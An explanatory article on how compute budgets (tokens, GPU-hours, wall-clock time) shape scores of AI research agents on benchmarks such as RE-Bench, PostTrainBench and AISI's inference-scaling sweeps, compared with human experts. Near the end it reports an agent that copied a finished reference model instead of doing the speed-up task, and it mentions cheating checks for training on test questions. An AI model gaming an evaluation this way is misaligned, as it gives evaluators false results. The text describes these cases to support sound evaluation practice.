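# Compute budgets in evaluations of AI research agents: whether they understate ability, and how to set them against human research spending

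## What is a compute budget in an evaluation of AI research agents?

An AI research agent is a large language model with access to a command line, files, the web and usually one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Given a goal, such as making a small model better at mathematics, it looks for data, writes training code, starts a training run, reads the result and decides what to try next, without human help. Evaluators give the agent a research task, let it work up to some limit and score what it submits. That limit is the agent's compute budget. Evaluators may set it in tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), dollars, GPUs or hours, and they usually combine several of these.

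*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation of this kind that covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The agent gets one of four small raw models, one of seven tests (such as school arithmetic or short programming problems) and a machine with one Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. It gets no starter code or training data. The agent submits a trained model, which the evaluators score on the test. A separate language model checks the agent's run for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and a run that fails the check gets the raw model's score.

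The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the agent's model to the machine. It shows the model the record of the work so far, runs any commands in the model's reply, adds the output to the record, and repeats. It also gives the model its instructions and shortens the record when it grows too long. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. On PostTrainBench, one OpenAI model scored more than twice as high in OpenAI's harness as in an open-source one.

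Evaluations score agents in different ways. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five recent conference papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to find their own. They divide the agent's result by the published one, so a score of 1.0 means the agent matched the paper. The published result is the human baseline, meaning the result that people reached on the same task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had that paper's authors grade the agents' work on a conference reviewer's scale from 1 to 6. They call this a shadow evaluation, and their project is called CRUX. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to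 a fixed quality in as few seconds as possible.

Laboratories and governments have their own reasons for wanting these numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the CRUX team, says that the leading laboratories' goal is to automate AI research with AI agents. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that this will happen. Companies already make claims about it. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Developers' safety policies also name automated AI research as a level of ability to watch for. METR notes that agents that matched people at every level of spending, across all of frontier AI research, would meet many of the definitions in those policies. Such a definition therefore has to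 specify how much an agent may spend.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that testing a model with too small a compute budget can make it look less capable than it would be in realistic use, and that this matters for decisions about deployment and risk.

### Tokens, GPU-hours and the clock

According to Kirgis and colleagues, each of their agents had to balance its own tokens, outside compute, and time. These run down at different rates, and an agent can run out of any one of them while it still has plenty of the others.

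The inference budget covers the agent's own reasoning and actions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards this budget but excludes the tokens of any separate model that grades the answers. Input tokens add up over a long run because the harness resends its working record to the model at each turn. Other evaluators set the cap in dollars of API credit, which is prepaid and used up as the developer charges for each token. A dollar cap is not interchangeable with a token cap. Rank and colleagues report API bills from under $35 to about $910, depending mainly on the choice of model.

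Experiment compute is the GPU time used by the training runs and tests the agent launches. It is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. METR gave its agents 32 H100 GPUs for up to five days, which comes to 3,840 GPU-hours if an agent holds all of them throughout. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, this would cost between $9,600 and $11,520. METR capped each run at $10,000 for tokens and GPUs together, so at those prices an agent that kept every GPU for the full five days would have had at most $400 left for tokens.

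Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, including any waiting. It depends on the other budgets. In earlier runs, METR's agents had one machine with eight GPUs. When METR let them run experiments in parallel on four such machines, it informally observed that they waited less and spent money on inference about twice as fast.

A sample run that Rank and colleagues print shows how one budget can run out while others don't. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100 to teach a small Google model to write short Python functions. It started a training job on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38 per cent done and needed nine more hours, and it hit a time limit and stopped. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the training finished. It repaired a missing file, tested the model, did one more training run with 48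 minutes left, and ended after 9 hours and 20 minutes. Its tokens had cost $4.62. Renting the GPU for that long would cost about $23 to $28 at the prices above, five or six times as much.

This agent didn't need more tokens. More hours or a second GPU might have let the first job finish, but a more careful plan would have shown at the start that a job needing almost fifteen hours wouldn't fit into ten. Both the cap and the agent's judgement affected the result, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

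An agent can also run out of money before it reaches its time limit. In one of the CRUX runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 of API credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

### One long attempt or several short ones

The same inference budget can go into one long attempt, which researchers call serial spending, or into several shorter ones, which they call parallel spending. In a long attempt, each step builds on the one before, and the agent can explore and go back to fix mistakes. Separate attempts share no information, but each gives the agent another chance to succeed.

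When parallel attempts at a task can only succeed or fail, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67 per cent of the time. When attempts are scored on a scale, the evaluator keeps the highest of the *k* scores, a practice known as best-of-*k*. This works only if a person or an automatic test can tell which attempt was best.

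Parallel spending doesn't help with a task that is too long for any single attempt. If a task takes at least 10 million tokens of work, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, while one attempt with the same total could succeed. Serial spending is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues got around this limit with compaction. Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, and the attempt continued. Such a summary can omit details, so a model in a long attempt may lose information that it would still have in a short one.

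The compute budget a score represents depends on how the evaluator reports repeated runs. Rank and colleagues ran their main agents three times on each task and report the average, which reflects the budget of a single run. Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran their agent three times, and report both the average and the best of the three. The best-of-three score uses three times the budget of a single run, so comparing it with a single run from another evaluation compares unequal budgets.

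### The budgets in five evaluations

The most common evaluations in this field allow very different budgets. RE-Bench, the oldest of those below, gives agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems to work on under time limits. The human experts worked in eight-hour attempts. The figures for agents' budgets on RE-Bench come from Garikaparthi and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks.

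| Evaluation | Inference budget | Experiment compute | Wall-clock time | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | about $123 | 640 GB of GPU memory (equal to eight 80 GB cards) | 8 to 32 hours | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| PostTrainBench | not part of the stated limit | one H100 | 10 hours | Rank and colleagues |
| ResearchGym | $10 to $20 | one GPU | 12 to 24 hours | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
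| CRUX shadow evaluations | $3,000 of API credit | GPU credit, separate from the API credit | six days (120 hours and a 24-hour extension) | Kirgis and colleagues |
| METR's NanoGPT runs | up to $10,000, shared with GPU time | 32 H100s, paid from the same $10,000 | up to 5 days | METR |

METR gives its agents a single budget for GPU time and tokens, so each dollar an agent spends on GPU time leaves a dollar less for tokens. In the CRUX runs, agents could not convert unused GPU credit into tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol ran short of tokens while it still had plenty of its other resources.

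Evaluators set these limits in different ways. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept only papers whose experiments fit on one modest GPU, so that other research groups could repeat their tests without a cluster. The CRUX team asked the original researchers how much compute an agent would need to answer one question from their work. Neither method is based on the point at which a particular agent stops improving. Once a benchmark is in use, its budget tends to stay the same, because changing it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. For example, *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses much newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but still follows PostTrainBench's official protocol of ten hours on one 80 GB GPU.

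### What a capped score can and cannot show

A compute budget raises two separate questions. The first is whether the cap hides ability, meaning that the same agent in the same harness would have scored higher with a larger budget. The second is whether the evaluator counted the same resources for the agent and the humans. ResearchGym compares an agent that had at most a day and about $20 with a method that a team of researchers published after an unknown amount of time, failed experiments and reading. A larger budget might not change the agent's score, and the comparison would still be uneven. An evaluator could also match the two sides' spending exactly and still stop both long before either ran out of ideas.

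The answer to the first question depends on the capability curve, which plots an agent's score against its compute budget. If the curve records the best result so far, it can never fall, because an agent that has reached a score of 40 keeps that score whatever it does next. The score at the cap is therefore no higher than the score at any larger budget. If the curve is still rising when the run stops, a larger budget would probably have raised the score further, so AISI treats such a score as a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues compare evaluating an agent on a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. An agent that fails on a tight budget may only have run out of tokens.

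A lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true figure is. The curve might flatten just past the cap, or it might keep rising well beyond it. Researchers usually plot these curves with spending on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. If the line climbs steadily on such a chart, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improves performance about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million did, but takes ten times as many additional tokens. The curve can therefore still be rising when further improvement is no longer worth the money.

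The bound also depends on sound measurement. When a score is noisy, the best of many readings drifts upwards even if nothing has improved. NanoGPT training times vary from run to run, so METR remeasured its agents' claimed improvements after the runs had ended, and some of the gains disappeared. An unchecked best-so-far curve may overstate what the agent achieved, in which case the score at the cap is not a valid lower bound. The argument for a lower bound also fails when the evaluator scores only the agent's final submission, since an agent with more time can replace good work with worse.

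A plateau, or flat stretch of the curve, may mark the agent's real limit, but it may equally come from the harness. McFadyen and colleagues say that limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long records can all stop a score from rising while tokens remain. Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has, through its prompts, harness and budget. A plateau under weak elicitation is only a lower bound on that ability. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques, and they present their results as a lower bound on what such techniques can elicit from a model.

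## How much does a cap on tokens lower the measured ability of agents?

AISI has run the widest tests of whether agents' scores keep rising past the usual caps. It published the first results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security firm Irregular each gave agents much larger budgets than usual for private hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. On about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

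McFadyen and colleagues took the same approach to other fields. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, a set of jobs at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many subjects
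- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' marking schemes

They also reused AISI's data from two cyber benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

Agents got much larger token budgets than usual, from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. Compaction let them keep working after the record of their work outgrew the context window. On the five main benchmarks, they could also submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of these attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The harness stopped an attempt early if a separate model classified three answers in a row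 as the same.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget that published tests usually allow and the cap in the sweep. To make the gains comparable, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the sweep | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
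|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the token budget above its usual level would add little to scores on either software benchmark. The evidence for this is better on SWE-Bench Pro than on TerminalBench, where the budget rose by little more than a third and all six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam averages both vary by more than ten points either way, and the FrontierMath average comes from only twelve problems. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million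 tokens.

AISI's summary of this work gives a much larger figure for software. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22 per cent on mathematics and academic questions. The software figure differs from the table mainly because it starts at 1 million tokens, while some published tests already allow 7 million or 16 million. The percentages also appear to be relative increases, although AISI doesn't say so. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points brought the average success rate to 62.5 per cent, a relative increase of about 23 per cent. If the software figure is also relative, it corresponds to about 13 percentage points, and agents capped at 1 million tokens would score about a fifth lower than they do with 10 million.

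HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold added almost nothing. AISI explains that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The agents had no tools on HealthBench, so they couldn't check their answers this way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grading model or the harness may also have caused the plateau.

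Repeated submission raised success rates on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains overlap with those from larger budgets, because each new submission uses more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when agents got feedback on whether they were right and 9 points when they didn't. Even in the runs without feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, although the agent couldn't tell which one was. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

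### When the cap is not what stops the agent

Most agents in these runs stopped before using up their tokens. In the runs without feedback, at least 92 per cent of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. An even larger budget in the same harness would probably have made little difference on the other four.

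An agent running out of tokens doesn't prove that it would have done better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate, because it was using its tokens on attempts that were making no progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised success on Cybench, but not on a benchmark of defensive security work. There, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

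The sweeps' method may exaggerate how much a cap lowers scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave each agent the full budget, then worked out its score at smaller budgets from how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. An agent that knows it has 30 million tokens may explore widely, while one with 1 million may go straight for an answer. An agent's score 1 million tokens into a long run could therefore be lower than its score under a real cap of 1 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

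### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task against the time a skilled person would take. Because the plot includes only the most efficient successful run for each task, the trend can't be due entirely to agents wasting tokens.

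Longer tasks usually use more tokens because the agent has more files to read, commands to run and errors to fix. Late steps can also use more tokens than early ones, because the agent's record is longer by then. If every task has the same cap, an agent may finish a short task with most of its tokens unused but reach the cap partway through a long one, which then counts as a failure.

AISI describes the relationship as a power law, which has the form

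tokens = *a* × (human time)^*b*

where *a* is a constant and *b* is the exponent. AISI estimates that *b* lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

In this invented example, a one-minute task needs 50,000 tokens, and an agent can solve all five tasks below if it gets enough tokens.

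| Time for a person | Tokens needed if *b* = 1.0 | Tokens needed if *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 million | 540,000 |
| 2 hours | 6 million | 1.4 million |
| 8 hours | 24 million | 3.8 million |
| 40 hours | 120 million | 11.6 million |

With an exponent of 1.0 and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the agent solves the first two tasks and runs out of tokens on the other three. It scores 40 per cent, and the longest task it solves is a 30-minute one. With a cap of 50 million, it scores 80 per cent and solves an eight-hour task. With an exponent of 0.7, it solves three tasks under the smaller cap and all five under the larger one.

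There was a similar result on The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The example also shows how a benchmark's overall score can rise smoothly with the budget even when no single task's score does, because each increase lets the agent complete a few more tasks. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Agents may be completing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. A higher cost for a longer task doesn't mean that the agent has become less efficient.

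### Does a week of work cost billions of tokens?

Alongside the exponent, AISI gives a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week.

These figures don't fit the exponent well. With an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and with 0.7 it needs about 18 times as many. Going from thousands of tokens for a minute to millions for an hour suggests a factor of about 1,000, which would need an exponent of about 1.7. Going from millions for an hour to billions for a 40-hour week would need about 1.9.

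"Thousands" and "millions" are loose enough terms that an exponent of 1.0 can fit the rule for tasks of up to an hour. If a one-minute task uses 25,000 tokens, an hour-long task uses 1.5 million. But a task that takes a 40-hour week then uses 60 million, far short of a billion. To reach a billion, the one-minute task would have to use more than 400,000. With an exponent of 0.7, even a million tokens for the one-minute task would give only about 230 million for the week-long one.

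The Last Ones supports the lower estimate, since 30 million tokens for 20 hours of human work is 1.5 million per hour. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would take an engineer weeks. But that figure is what one model used, while the exponent describes the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. The rule of thumb may reflect how many tokens agents typically use on very long tasks, including those used on mistakes.

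The paper by McFadyen and colleagues has no data on human completion times, so it can't settle the question. AISI has described the full analysis as forthcoming. Until it appears, the exponent is the better guide because AISI fitted it to data, but it may be too low. The data include only solved tasks, and leaving out long tasks that needed more tokens than any agent had makes the line look flatter than it is.

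*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar exponent with different data. It compared the tokens that models generated on a website's mathematical programming puzzles with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4, the exponent was 0.644, and only five of the study's fits gave an exponent above 1. The study has the same gap because it included only problems that a model solved at least half the time.

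Human time is also a rough measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

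### The effect on time-horizon trends

Evaluators often track progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI uses a success rate of 80 per cent for its cyber tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it had estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

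A larger token cap raises the measured time horizon of agents. For the best current models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives this as a doubling every 40 to 50 days, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller cap. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier estimate of 4.7 months, because that estimate covers a longer period.

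The horizon grew sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours, when the token cap grew 20-fold. That is less than the power law alone would predict. If tokens were the only limit, the horizon would have grown 20-fold with an exponent of 1.0 and about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.7. Some of the longer tasks must be beyond the models for other reasons. An 80 per cent success rate also takes more than one lucky run that uses few tokens, and the power law describes only the runs that use the fewest.

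The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. METR quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are so high that time horizons become "impossible to calculate". AISI has since calculated them with a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives an estimate even when a model fails very few tasks, but the estimate then depends more on the method's assumptions. AISI has good evidence that a small cap lowers the horizon, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect and for the 60 per cent difference in trend.

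### Why newer models gain more

AISI says that extra budget rarely changed cyber results before November 2025. Earlier models lost track of their work, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long periods. A model that makes a serious mistake after 2 million tokens can benefit from another 48 million only if it finds the mistake and goes back.

McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models score higher. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones, and they solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. The evidence that newer models needed fewer tokens was clear on only four of the six. Newer models therefore gain more at large budgets mainly because they can solve more of the hard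 tasks that need many tokens.

Newer models also do more with one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tight cap on each attempt therefore lowers newer models' scores more than it lowered those of older models, even if the evaluator allows several attempts.

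Newer models don't consistently get more out of each token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, newer models' scores rose more steeply with budget than older models' on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but about as steeply on the other three benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

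### How far this applies to AI research

AISI's tests mainly cover hacking, software and mathematics, where an agent can often check its own work quickly. Some AI research is similar, since an agent can run its training code, read any error messages and test the resulting model. But an agent with an open research question has no test for whether an idea is worth pursuing, and even a clear experiment may take hours to give a result.

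METR's software tasks are also tidier than real research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rates them on sixteen signs of messiness. The average task has 3.2 of these signs, and none has more than 8. METR says its tasks differ from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context.

On post-training tasks, which are closer to AI research, scores improved less as agents used more tokens. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents' scores against the tokens they had used. On school arithmetic, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On hard competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The study concludes that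 extra tokens help an agent refine its first strategy but don't lead it to a better one. The agents' use of time and GPUs rose along with their use of tokens, so the study can't isolate the effect of tokens.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found slower but continuing gains on 71 research and engineering tasks, including model development. The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 as runs went on, even though the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 per cent. The study measured progress against running time, so it doesn't show what a token cap alone would do.

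AISI's sweeps varied the number of tokens but not experiment compute, which can also limit scores. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, and the model's successes on the first tier of tasks rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. Some of the remaining failures across the benchmark were sound attacks that needed more than sixteen hours of computation. More tokens wouldn't have helped with those, or with the PostTrainBench training job that was too long for its ten-hour limit.

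## How do agents and human experts compare when both get more time?

More time helps people as well as agents. Whether a cap makes agents look weaker next to people depends on whose scores rise faster as the budget grows. To find out, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Bench*, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts on seven research-engineering tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. Neev Parikh, one of the paper's co-authors at METR, described the tasks in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview from December 2024:

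- Two tasks are about speed: rewriting a piece of low-level GPU code, and shortening the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model.
- Three are about lowering a model's prediction error. One asks for the best settings for a model that is too large to train within the rules, using only experiments on smaller ones. Another asks for a language model built without division or exponentiation. The last asks for the repair of a model whose table of word representations METR had scrambled.
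- Two are about beating another model's answers: training the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, and writing a harness that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

Each task comes with working but poor starting code, which scores 0. A score of 1 means matching a reference solution that the task's designer typically spent several days to a week on. The first improvements are easy to find and later ones are much harder, so going from 0.5 to 1 takes more skill than going from 0 to 0.5. In eight hours, 82 per cent of the experts' attempts scored above 0 and 24 per cent matched or beat the reference solution.

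The agents and human experts worked on the same machines. The design allowed up to eight GPUs per task, but according to Parikh no task used more than six H100s, and the Rust task needed none. Both groups could use the internet, and the experts could also use chatbots. METR found its experts through its professional network, leading PhD programmes and the later stages of its own hiring process. It gave each expert a task that suited their background, while the agents had to do all seven tasks.

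The agents ran on models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

### How METR put together 32 hours

METR divided the larger budgets into separate attempts and kept the best score, so no expert or agent spent 32 hours on a single attempt.

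| Total time per task | Experts | Agents, in half-hour attempts | Agents, in two-hour attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | the first two hours of an eight-hour attempt | best of 4 | one attempt | agents 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | one attempt | best of 16 | best of 4 | experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | best of 4 different people | best of 64 | best of 16 | experts twice as high |

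To get an average for four experts, METR repeatedly drew four random expert attempts at the task and averaged the best result from each draw. It did the same for agents, using larger groups of attempts.

Parikh said that for every model in the study, many short attempts did much better than one eight-hour attempt. The agents wrote and tested a first solution within minutes, then often got stuck repeating the same approach. Deleting their work and starting again was more useful than letting them continue. The experts achieved little in the first two hours, which they mostly spent reading the code and looking up methods, but then improved quickly.

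The 32-hour figure for people probably understates what one expert could do in 32 hours, because it comes from four people who each started from nothing. One expert would do the reading only once and could build on what they had learned, including which ideas had failed.

METR compared agents and experts by time because that was simpler than varying spending on labour and compute separately. The paper also charts scores against dollars, but it counts only the experts' pay and the agents' tokens. Leaving out experiment compute makes agents look cheaper relative to people than they are. Parikh guessed, with little confidence, that an agent used between a few dollars and some tens of dollars of tokens an hour. If an agent used $10 an hour and an expert earned $100, the expert would cost ten times as much. Adding six H100s at $2.50 an hour each would bring the totals to $25 and $115, so the expert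 would cost less than five times as much.

### What best-of-*k* adds to a score

The gain from keeping the best of *k* attempts depends on how much the attempts differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best is

mean + *c* × standard deviation

where *c* depends only on *k*. The last column below applies this to an invented agent whose attempts average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

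| Attempts (*k*) | *c* | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the best of a hundred attempts by an agent that is no better at the task than it was in the first row. Parikh insisted that an honest comparison must include the cost of all the attempts, since nobody could have known in advance which one would be best.

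Going from 1 attempt to 4 raises the expected best score by about 1.0 standard deviations, from 4 to 16 by about 0.7, and from 16 to 64 by about 0.6. In RE-Bench, the experts went from one attempt at 8 hours to the best of four at 32 hours, the step with the largest gain in the table. Over the same range, agents working in half-hour attempts went from 16 to 64, which adds less. Some of the experts' faster improvement may therefore come from how METR divided up the time, and not from a greater ability to use a long stretch of it. How much is hard to say, because it also depends on how widely the experts' and agents' scores varied.

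### When the best score is only a lucky reading

The formula also applies when the differences between attempts are measurement error. Suppose a training script takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second between runs. An agent tries 100 changes to the script, none of which has any effect, and times each once. The fastest run will take about 97.5 seconds, which looks like a 2.5 per cent improvement. If the agent runs that version again, it will take about 100 seconds.

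Usually some of the changes do help. The share of the winner's apparent lead over the average that is real is then, on average,

true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the changes alter the script's true running time with a standard deviation of one second, and timing noise has the same standard deviation, the fastest of 100 readings will look about 3.5 seconds faster than average. A second measurement of that version will show only about half that gain, because noise accounts for half the variance in the readings.

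Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the winner, measuring it several more times and reporting the average of only the new readings. Reporting the best of the new readings would bring the error back.

Rerunning the winning attempt doesn't catch cheating, because a cheat will score just as well the second time. Parikh described an agent that was supposed to speed up a training job but instead copied over the finished reference model, so the training took no time. Evaluators who keep the highest-scoring attempt will always select one like that over an honest one. The more attempts they allow, the more likely one of them cheats, so someone has to read the winning attempt as well as time it.

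### What later models score on RE-Bench

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are close to automating AI research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method, which largely follows METR's. The agent gets 32 hours per task, split into 16 attempts of two hours. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access.

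Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports average scores in this test of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. In the 2024 interview, Parikh said one of the best agent results was about 0.6, with 64 hours per task.

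An average above 1 means that the best of 16 attempts typically beats a solution that three-quarters of the experts' attempts didn't reach in eight hours. It doesn't show whether the agent would beat the best of four experts, which is the human result for the same 32 hours. Google DeepMind still places both models below its alert threshold, which is meant to warn before a model can fully automate any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost as the people. RE-Bench fixes the number of hours, so it can't show whether an agent meets the cost condition.

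Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page has more recent results for other developers' models, from logs that METR has published. These count each attempt as a pass or a fail, so they aren't comparable with the scores above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9 per cent of its attempts, GPT-5 passed 38 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35 per cent, though it can average more than 1 in Google DeepMind's tests. Google DeepMind keeps the best of 16 attempts, which helps explain the difference.

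The score on a pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench is already 97 per cent, so a larger budget could hardly raise that score, even if it made the agent's work much better.

### PaperBench

Agents also led early and fell behind later on a longer kind of task. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference, writing all the code themselves without seeing the original code. A language model graded the results against a marking scheme with 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. Agents had up to 12 hours and one A10, a much weaker GPU than an H100. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21 per cent of the requirements by weight.

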